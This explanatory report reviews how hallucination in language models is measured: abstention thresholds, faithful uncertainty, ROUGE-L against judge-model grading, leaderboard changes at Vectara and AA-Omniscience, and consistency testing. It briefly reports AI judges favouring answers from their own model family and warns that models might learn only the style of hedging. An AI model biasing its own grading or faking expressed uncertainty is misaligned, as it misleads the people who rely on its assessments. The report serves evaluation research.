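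In one study, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated confidence threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and average accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The trained model responds to the threshold, but 81% is well short of the 90% requested. These averages work out to about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Four of the eight benchmarks also tested maths or HotpotQA, so the averages are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar subjects.

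### Can better grading solve the problem?

A penalty gives a model a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help the model tell which of its answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues consider this the deeper problem. They cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. A model can't report an error if nothing in its internal activity distinguishes that error from a fact.

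OpenAI also lists limits of its proposal. A score with only three outcomes gives harmless and dangerous errors the same penalty, and it works poorly for long answers. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies by user, so any threshold a benchmark sets is somewhat arbitrary.

Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, called faithful uncertainty, in which the model words each answer according to how likely it is to give the same answer again. It would say "I am confident" when it would probably repeat the answer, and "I might be mistaken" when it might well give a different one. If a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the user that some may be wrong. The researchers argue that this goal is achievable because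 the model's words need to match only its own behaviour, which developers can check without knowing the right answers.

They respond to the complaint that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a model need only flag the doubtful date or line of code. They accept that better probes may yet find a general signal of truth, but doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact. They also warn that a model might learn only the style of hedging, for example by sounding unsure whenever a rare name comes up.

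Like repeated sampling, the proposal fails when a model always gives the same wrong answer, because the model would faithfully express confidence in it. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. Such mistakes may be common. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw agreement with itself, without converting it into actual accuracy, the ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 even on familiar subjects, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 after the conversion. The model agreed with itself much more often than it was right, so a user who reads "I am confident" as "this is probably true" would still be misled. Correcting for that requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the subjects where the training has to transfer.

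## How much of a reported gain comes from the way answers are scored?

In the worst cases, most of a hallucination detector's apparent success comes from how the answers are scored. Some detectors looked good when researchers graded answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer, but did little better than guessing when a judge model graded the same answers. Others did about as well under both kinds of grading, and a few did better with the judge model. Judge models are usually the better graders, but their mistakes can also favour one detector over another.

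### How ROUGE-L grades an answer

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words:

precision = L / number of words in the model's answer

recall = L / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L F1 score reaches a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.3 and gives examples of the resulting errors. One model, asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer was "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the correct answer counts as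 wrong. Another question asked how many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*. A model answered "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the false answer counts as right.

When the reference is a single word, an answer of six or more words cannot reach a ROUGE-L score of 0.3, because its F1 is at most 2/7, or about 0.29. Most references in the usual question sets have only one or two words (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*), so ROUGE-L scores on them depend largely on how short the answer is.

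A judge model reads the question, the reference and the answer, then labels the answer. Janiak and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and showed it examples. In one example, the reference is only the name Robert Downey Jr., and a full sentence naming him as the actor who played Iron Man counts as correct.

### The same detectors under two graders

Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 11,602 questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open (a set of real Google searches). They graded the same answers with both ROUGE-L and the judge, so only the scoring differed.

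Semantic entropy was one of the six. Of the other five, perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and length-normalised entropy extends this to ten sampled answers. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal activity varies between samples, while LogDet and eRank measure how widely it spreads within one answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, with answer length added as a baseline.

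| | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

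Changing the grader changed the ranking of the six detectors. Under ROUGE-L, eRank was best for Llama and EigenScore was best for Mistral. Under the judge, semantic entropy was best for both models, and its scores changed least overall. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank into a hallucination detector themselves. It scored 0.925 for Mistral on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L but 0.678 under the judge, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead developers.

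The conclusion that performance dropped steeply "across all methods" is too strong. In 8 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and question set, the AUROC was higher when the judge scored the answers. For example, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues got 45.9% by dividing the drop by the lower score, although elsewhere in the paper they divide by the original score, which would give 31% here. The loss is still severe, since perplexity's advantage over guessing (0.5) shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

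### Which grader was right?

Three annotators independently labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE-L and the judge each identified 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% for the judge. So ROUGE-L's main fault was rejecting correct answers. Janiak and colleagues say in one passage that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, which is the reverse of what their table shows.

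The researchers deliberately picked cases where the two graders disagreed, so the 40% and 74% are not estimates for ordinary answers. Both figures are probably worse than they would be on a random sample. But the graders can't have disagreed on all 200 answers. If they had, each grader would have missed every hallucination the other caught, and they could not both have caught 96%.

In a larger check, reported in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) collected four human labels for each of 450 randomly chosen answers. Of the seven grading methods they compared, judge models agreed best with the human labels.

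### How answer length distorts the results

Random grading errors do little harm to a comparison. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader mislabels each one with probability p. Ielanskyi and colleagues give the result:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 and one with 0.70 scores 0.66, so both scores drop but the ranking stays the same.

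ROUGE-L's errors are not random, since they fall mostly on long answers. Santilli and colleagues proved that when a detector and a grader are biased by the same thing, the detector's AUROC shifts systematically. For example, suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are right. A detector that flags every long answer has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader labels the short answers correctly but fails all the long ones. It marks 25 answers as right, all of them short, and 75 as wrong, 50 of them long. Draw one answer from each group:

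- There is a 2/3 chance that the "wrong" answer is long, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- There is a 1/3 chance that both are short. This is a tie, which counts as half.

The measured AUROC is 0.67 + 0.17 ≈ 0.83, although the detector cannot tell true answers from false ones. As with the pooled tasks in RAGTruth, the score reflects its ability to detect something else.

Mistral often wrote long answers despite an instruction to be brief. Only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under the judge. Answer length was then the best "detector" in the table, with an AUROC of 0.908. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no facts, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

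Showing the models five examples of short answers brought the acceptance rates of ROUGE-L and the judge closer together. Without examples, ROUGE-L accepted 24.2% of Llama's answers on NQ-Open and the judge accepted 43.2%. With examples, the rates were 28.1% and 29.2%. For Mistral, the gap remained wide even with examples (20.9% against 35.8%).

Length is somewhat useful for spotting wrong answers, which tended to be longer even when the judge did the grading. With the five examples, the best length measure scored 0.751 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, while the best detector scored 0.784 and 0.732. Janiak and colleagues conclude that simple length measures rival complex detectors. But the best length measure for Llama was how much the length varied between samples, which scored only 0.610 for Mistral, so a developer would not have known in advance which measure to use.

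Santilli and colleagues got a less favourable result for length measures, which competed well under ROUGE-L but ranked last under judge models. They asked for one complete sentence, whereas Janiak and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, so a long answer may have been a warning sign only in Janiak's tests.

### Choosing a grader can change the winner

Researchers can also make a favoured method look better by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures of uncertainty and counted how often each came in the top three. Perplexity did so 12.5% of the time when they averaged the results of several judges, and 44% of the time when they picked the grader that suited it best. For semantic entropy, the rate rose from 12.5% to 33%.

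A poor grader can also lead an honest developer to the wrong choice. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. They first graded by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches a listed reference. This method rejected 42% of the correct answers. The adjustments chosen this way seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239 over the model's unadjusted confidence, but when people graded the same 141 answers, the adjustments made the score 0.103 worse. With these adjustments, a system that withheld answers below 80% confidence would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On 144 new answers, the adjustments made the score only 0.017 worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

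### Do hallucination metrics agree?

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of metrics on a much larger scale, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, five decoding methods and four datasets. TruthfulQA and FaithDial supplied questions and conversations for the models to answer. HaluEval and BEGIN came with answers already labelled for hallucination. FaithDial and BEGIN both consist of conversations based on a supplied text.

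The six sets were:

- Word overlap, including ROUGE-L.
- Similarity of meaning, including K-BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of an answer and its source.
- UniEval, a model trained to rate consistency and support from the source.
- Q², which turns the answer into questions and checks whether the source answers them in the same way.
- Two classifiers, one called Critic, trained on conversations, and one a judge model. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but they used the smaller GPT-4o mini.
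- An ensemble that combines five of these metrics.

The table shows how well the main metrics matched the existing labels, using an F1 score weighted by how common each label is.

| | BEGIN, CMU-DoG | BEGIN, TopicalChat | BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
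| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The judge had the best average score and was the only metric that never fell below 0.66. The ensemble came close on average but did badly on HaluEval's dialogues. Some high scores mean little. UniEval flagged all but one of the 2,950 CMU-DoG answers and still scored 0.75, because most were hallucinations. On TopicalChat, flagging almost every answer scored 0.74, which was higher than the judge's score.

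Agreement between the metrics was mostly weak, so a change to a model could improve its score on one metric and worsen it on another. For example, only the judge's scores improved consistently with model size, while K-BERTScore sometimes got worse.

Two improvements did appear under most of the metrics. Instruction-tuned models hallucinated less than base models, and models hallucinated less when decoding searched for the most probable text than when it picked words at random.

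Under the judge's instructions for TruthfulQA, an answer counted as a hallucination if it went beyond the listed correct answers, even if it was fully consistent with them. A model could therefore lose points for adding a true detail.

### Lenient and strict judges

Like verifiers, judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. Varying the prompt and the amount of reasoning gave 60 judges, whose accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers the verdict counted as correct was the judges' majority verdict.

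With a short prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. With a long, detailed prompt, this fell to 52%. The amount of reasoning made no real difference. If a judge makes 35 errors in 1,000 answers, the short-prompt pattern raises a model's measured accuracy by about 2.2 points and the long-prompt pattern raises it by 0.2. A developer who changed the judges' prompt between two tests could therefore report a two-point change that had nothing to do with the model.

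The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. In Sun's study of decoding methods, two judges' scores for the same method differed by roughly 20 points. Detectors' scores depend less on how strict the judge is, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using a single judge can still leave a margin of error of about ±0.08 in AUROC. Using four different judges roughly halved that margin.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. Many of the rejected answers were correct but less specific than the reference. Incomplete references cause the same problem. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers one benchmark marks as wrong are factually correct. Judges given only the references tend to repeat these errors, though giving them retrieved facts helps.

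### Preference for long answers and related models

Language models used as judges often favour the longer of two answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the model judges' preference for longer responses was 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. People may have good reasons to prefer a fuller answer, so only the difference suggests bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

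Some judges also favour their own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports this for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even after correcting for length, while some Llama models rated their own answers too harshly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people and with unrelated judges, and found favouritism in most pairs from the same family. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect similar favouritism in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which graded only answers from another Gemini model. Its errors almost always consisted of accepting wrong answers.

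Most of this evidence concerns judgments of general quality, and a judge's preferences affect the score less when it checks a short answer against a reference. Favouritism should also largely cancel out when a developer compares one model with and without a fix. It matters more when the fix adds a second model, such as a verifier that rewrites answers, or when a leaderboard compares different companies' models. A preference for length does not cancel out if the fix makes answers longer or shorter.

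### How graders count refusals

Researchers also have to decide how to score "I don't know". The grading instructions in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) give a missing answer zero points, the same as a hallucination. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives refusals their own label, and its judge matched a human annotator at least 98% of the time, so labeling refusals separately doesn't have to make grading less reliable.

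Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. When given five examples, Llama refused to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers counted as its hallucinations. A detector could raise its score on this data just by recognising refusals, which users can spot without help.

Refusals also help explain why metrics disagree. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer in the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues. K-BERTScore gave these replies low scores because they shared little with the source, while Critic and the judge gave them high scores because they contained nothing false. The scoring of abstentions also affected the result on new answers in the study by Feng and colleagues. The harm from the adjusted confidence was not statistically significant when they left out 32 abstentions, but it tripled to 0.051 and became significant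 when they counted the abstentions as failures.

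## Do low hallucination rates survive a change of questions?

A model's low hallucination rate often rises when the questions change. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% to 4.9% on a well-known leaderboard, depending on how much reasoning it did. A few months later, the leaderboard's owner replaced the test, and GPT-5's rate on the new one was above 10%. But the best models have improved. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of hard factual questions, the top score rose from 5 to 54 in about a year, even though the questions got harder.

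Claims about whole models are harder to check than claims about methods. A researcher can test a probe or a verifier by running the same model with and without it. But when a company releases a new model, it has usually changed the training data, the training method and the amount of reasoning at once, so outsiders can only compare the finished products.

### Vectara replaces its test

Vectara has run a public leaderboard of faithfulness since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and the company's trained checker, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that a model refuses to summarise don't count against it.

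By 2025 the leading models' scores were so close that Vectara's leaderboard could hardly separate them, so Vectara launched a new version late that year. The table compares the old and new versions as described in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025). The new scorer's version number comes from DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a guide for software developers.

| | Old test | New test |
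|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000, mostly news from CNN and the Daily Mail | 7,731, from ten fields including law, medicine and finance |
| Length | Short | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Instructions | Use only the passage and cover its core information | Use only the passage, do not infer anything, and stay under 20% of its length |
| Scorer | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Articles counted | The 831 that every model summarised | Every article that the model in question summarised |

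About half of the new articles are deliberately difficult. One of the easier ones is a journalist's account of her panic attacks. A harder one, from a chip's manual, explains which pins set the order in which the device tries to start up.

Five models have figures for both versions. In its announcement, Vectara gave exact new rates for only a few models and said the others exceeded 10%.

| | Old test, August 2025 | New test |
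|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (first version), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | Over 10% |

The hallucination rates of GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4 at least doubled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two newer models that were not in the August table, also had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%.

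The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, went from outside the top 40 on the old test to first on the new one. GPT-5 with high reasoning had ranked 13th on the old test. Anyone who used the old leaderboard to choose between the two for summarising long contracts would have picked GPT-5, which did worse than Flash-Lite on the new test's long and difficult texts.

### How much of the rise comes from the articles?

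Vectara changed the articles, the instructions and the scorer at the same time, so the two tables cannot show how much each change contributed. An earlier change of scorer gives some idea of how large the scorer's effect can be. The first leaderboard used HHEM-1.0, and Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* later introduced a replacement that the company described as better at detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

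Some old models appear both in the August 2025 table and in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023). For four of them, the share of articles summarised and the average summary length match to the first decimal place, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries.

| | Average summary | HHEM-1.0, 2023 | HHEM-2.1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 words | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 words | 3.5% | 1.9% |
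| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 words | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 words | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The new scorer nearly halved the measured hallucination rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and doubled it for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B seemed to hallucinate about twice as often as GPT-4 in 2023 and six times as often in 2025, even though the outputs being scored were the same. A change of scorer alone could therefore account for a doubling, though here it raised the rates of some models and lowered those of others.

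The articles also seem to affect the hallucination rate. Within the new test, which uses the same instructions and scorer for every article, Vectara found higher rates on the difficult articles than on the easy ones, and generally higher rates on longer texts. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two leaderboards, but it isn't conclusive, because the scorer may make more mistakes on a long technical manual than on a short news story.

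Longer summaries may explain part of the rise. On the old test, most models wrote between 60 and 120 words. The new instructions allow up to 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article. If each claim in a summary has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims will contain an error 2.5% of the time, and one with 25 claims about 12% of the time. The hallucination rate per summary is almost five times as high, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

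Vectara has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. High rates for well-known models help to sell such products. One of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, also ranked fifth in the August 2025 table, with a rate of 0.9%. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the company keeps the new articles private. Keeping them private also prevents developers from training their models on them.

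Newer models have done somewhat better on the new articles. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), which copies Vectara's figures from May 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, about a quarter lower than Gemini 3 Pro. But a more capable model is not necessarily a more faithful summariser. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher rate (12.0%) than Claude Haiku 4.5 (9.8%), a smaller and older model from the same company.

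### What AA-Omniscience measures

While Vectara tests whether a model sticks to a text, AA-Omniscience tests what it can recall without documents or search, and whether it abstains when it can't recall the answer. Its first version covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention.

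An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tried them on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. The results therefore measure how models handle difficult questions, not how often they are wrong in ordinary use. Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and is told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

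For c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, its score and hallucination rate are:

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models. Comparing a new model's score on version 1.1 with a rival's score on version 1 would therefore put the new model at a disadvantage, and swapping the versions would give it an advantage.

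Artificial Analysis has published some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is the maximum. The correlation would stay high even if every model gained ten points on the public questions, but the average public score was 0.2 points lower than the private one. This is good evidence that memorised questions do not explain the results in general, although a single model could be an exception. It does not show how models would do on other kinds of questions, because the same process produced both groups.

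### The best models have improved

At launch in late 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. By spring 2026 the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

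The next table splits some of these scores into right answers, wrong answers and the rest. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the figures for each model. The others follow from the two formulas and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
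| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to about one question in 20, while the best model of 2025 did so for almost one in three on an easier set of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did, so abstention does not fully explain the lower error rate.

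Carbon scored 54, and both knowledge and abstention contributed to its lead. If it guessed as readily as Opus 4.1 when it lacked the answer, it would score about 38. If it knew only as much as Opus 4.1 but still abstained as it does now, it would score about 29.

Claude Fable 5.1's improvement over Opus 4.1, by contrast, comes entirely from greater knowledge. It answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is even higher than Opus 4.1's, although it gives fewer wrong answers in total because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly.

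The benchmark ranks Carbon above Fable 5.1 because it subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. If the penalty were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would rank higher. A person who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while a company whose customers act on the answers would probably do better with Carbon.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. News coverage has confused the two Gemini models. The headline of an article by Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Argon's low rate comes with fewer correct answers. Its score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, some 10 points fewer than Carbon.

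The judge model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash, might be biased towards Carbon, since both are Google models. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human graders' more closely than those of the alternatives they tried, and bias could hardly explain the gap between 5% and 22% wrong answers.

### GPT-5 in outside tests

In 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less prone to factual errors than its earlier models. Outside tests support this claim for some kinds of error and some earlier models, but not for others.

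Vectara's old leaderboard supports part of the claim. GPT-5 with high reasoning had a hallucination rate of 1.4%, about 80% lower than the 6.8% of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. But GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, had a rate of 1.5%. A company could therefore report either a drop of about 80% or almost no change, depending on which earlier model it used for comparison.

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested how well 37 models avoid factual errors and stay consistent with their context. GPT-5 also did well here, with two versions ranking first and second, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus series.

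Results on AA-Omniscience are much less favourable. GPT-5 with high reasoning tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy at launch, but it answered about half of the questions incorrectly, despite instructions to abstain when unsure, and was among the less reliable models tested. Its successor GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in spring 2026, when it answered more questions correctly than its competitors but was less likely to abstain when it didn't have the answer.

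These results are compatible. GPT-5 summarised short news articles faithfully, did worse on long and technical ones, and guessed too often when it had to recall obscure facts, so a single hallucination percentage can't describe its performance on all three tasks.

OpenAI's claim for the smaller GPT-5 mini held up better, although the improvement was smaller than on SimpleQA. On Vectara's old test, the hallucination rate fell from 4.6% for o4-mini to 3.2% for GPT-5 mini, a reduction of less than a third, compared with about two thirds on SimpleQA. The difference is unsurprising, because GPT-5 mini avoided errors on SimpleQA mostly by abstaining. It could not lower its rate that way on Vectara's test, where both models agreed to summarise almost every article.

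### Right once or right every time?

Most leaderboards report one run, which is usually enough for an average over thousands of questions. Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience ten times with a sample of models, and the overall scores barely moved. But individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. If a model gets 50 questions wrong that it answered correctly the day before, and gets 50 others right that it had missed, its score stays the same.

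The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such changes in chatbots in public use. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the answers to 22 of these questions, all graded by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. The main problems were outdated information presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Clear failures of consistency were less common, though one model abandoned a coherent answer. The study covers too few questions to show how often such failures happen.

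Models are more likely to switch between right and wrong answers when a question is slightly reworded than when it is repeated verbatim. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, asking each question in seven equivalent wordings and five times per wording. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of comparisons with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got about 1% of the questions right and so had little room to vary.

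Even with a model set to always choose its most likely word, repeated runs with identical wording differed in up to 4.9% of cases. So when a developer reports an improvement of two or three points on a small benchmark, rerunning the old model with slightly different prompts might produce a change of the same size.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests consistency on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran 18 models several times. The five best got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when each had to be right across repeated runs and all the related versions.

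The best model scored 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The score is the percentage of groups of four related questions that a model answered without a mistake. The best model's share of wrong answers is therefore much smaller than the roughly one in 13 easy questions that Rojas reports.

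Some of the drop from 97% to 86% is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score therefore mostly reflects how a 3% error rate adds up over repeated use, rather than a separate weakness. A model that reads 1,000 invoices a day at 97% accuracy will get about 30 of them wrong.

The test probably makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are, because Kelly and colleagues removed every question that five earlier models all answered correctly in each of four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images rather than from hallucinating facts. Extra reasoning helped much less with these image errors than with text.

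## What must a report contain for its claim to be checked?

Outsiders can check a claimed reduction in hallucination if the developer states exactly what it counted, reports accuracy and abstention alongside the error rate, and publishes the model's answers. Other teams found most of the failures in earlier sections only by redoing the work, but a fuller original report would have exposed many of them immediately. Researchers have proposed most of the items such a report needs, but the law requires very few of them.

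### A combined checklist

The table combines two published lists and adds some items that neither includes. Sun listed seven requirements after the controlled test of decoding methods. Dubanowska and colleagues at Samsung wrote their guidelines after finding that much of detectors' scores on RAGTruth came from differences between its tasks.

| What to report | Failure it would expose | Sun | Dubanowska and colleagues |
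|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of hallucination and the total used for the rate | A "hallucination-free" promise that covers only whether cited documents exist | No | Definition only |
| Right answers and abstentions, beside wrong answers | A lower error rate that comes from leaving more questions unanswered | Partly | No |
| Overlap between training and test questions | A trained method that has memorised part of the benchmark | Yes | No |
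| Simple baselines | A detector that works no better than measuring answer length | Yes | Yes |
| Results on a current model | A gain that appears only on old models with low starting scores | No | No |
| A dataset not used for training or tuning | A detector that falls to guessing on new material | Advised separately | Yes |
| Results for each task | A high pooled score that comes from recognising the task | No | Yes |
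| Judges from two model families, checked against people | A gain that depends on one judge's habits | Judges only | No |
| An audit of the answer key | Correct answers marked wrong | No | No |
| Questions fixed and broken, with a confidence interval | A difference that chance could easily produce | Interval only | No |
| Prompts, exact model versions and raw outputs | Grading errors and model changes that nobody could otherwise trace | No | No |

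If a developer published only one of these items, the raw outputs would probably be the most useful. With them, another team could apply a new judge, count the refusals, separate the tasks and test answer length as a baseline, all without running the model. Companies also retire old models, after which the outputs may be the only evidence left.

### Where the two published lists differ

The lists differ mainly because they cover different kinds of fix. Sun tested methods that change what a model writes, so the results depended on how judge models graded the new answers. The seven requirements are based on that study's controls, such as several grading prompts and repeated runs, so they mostly concern grading and chance variation.

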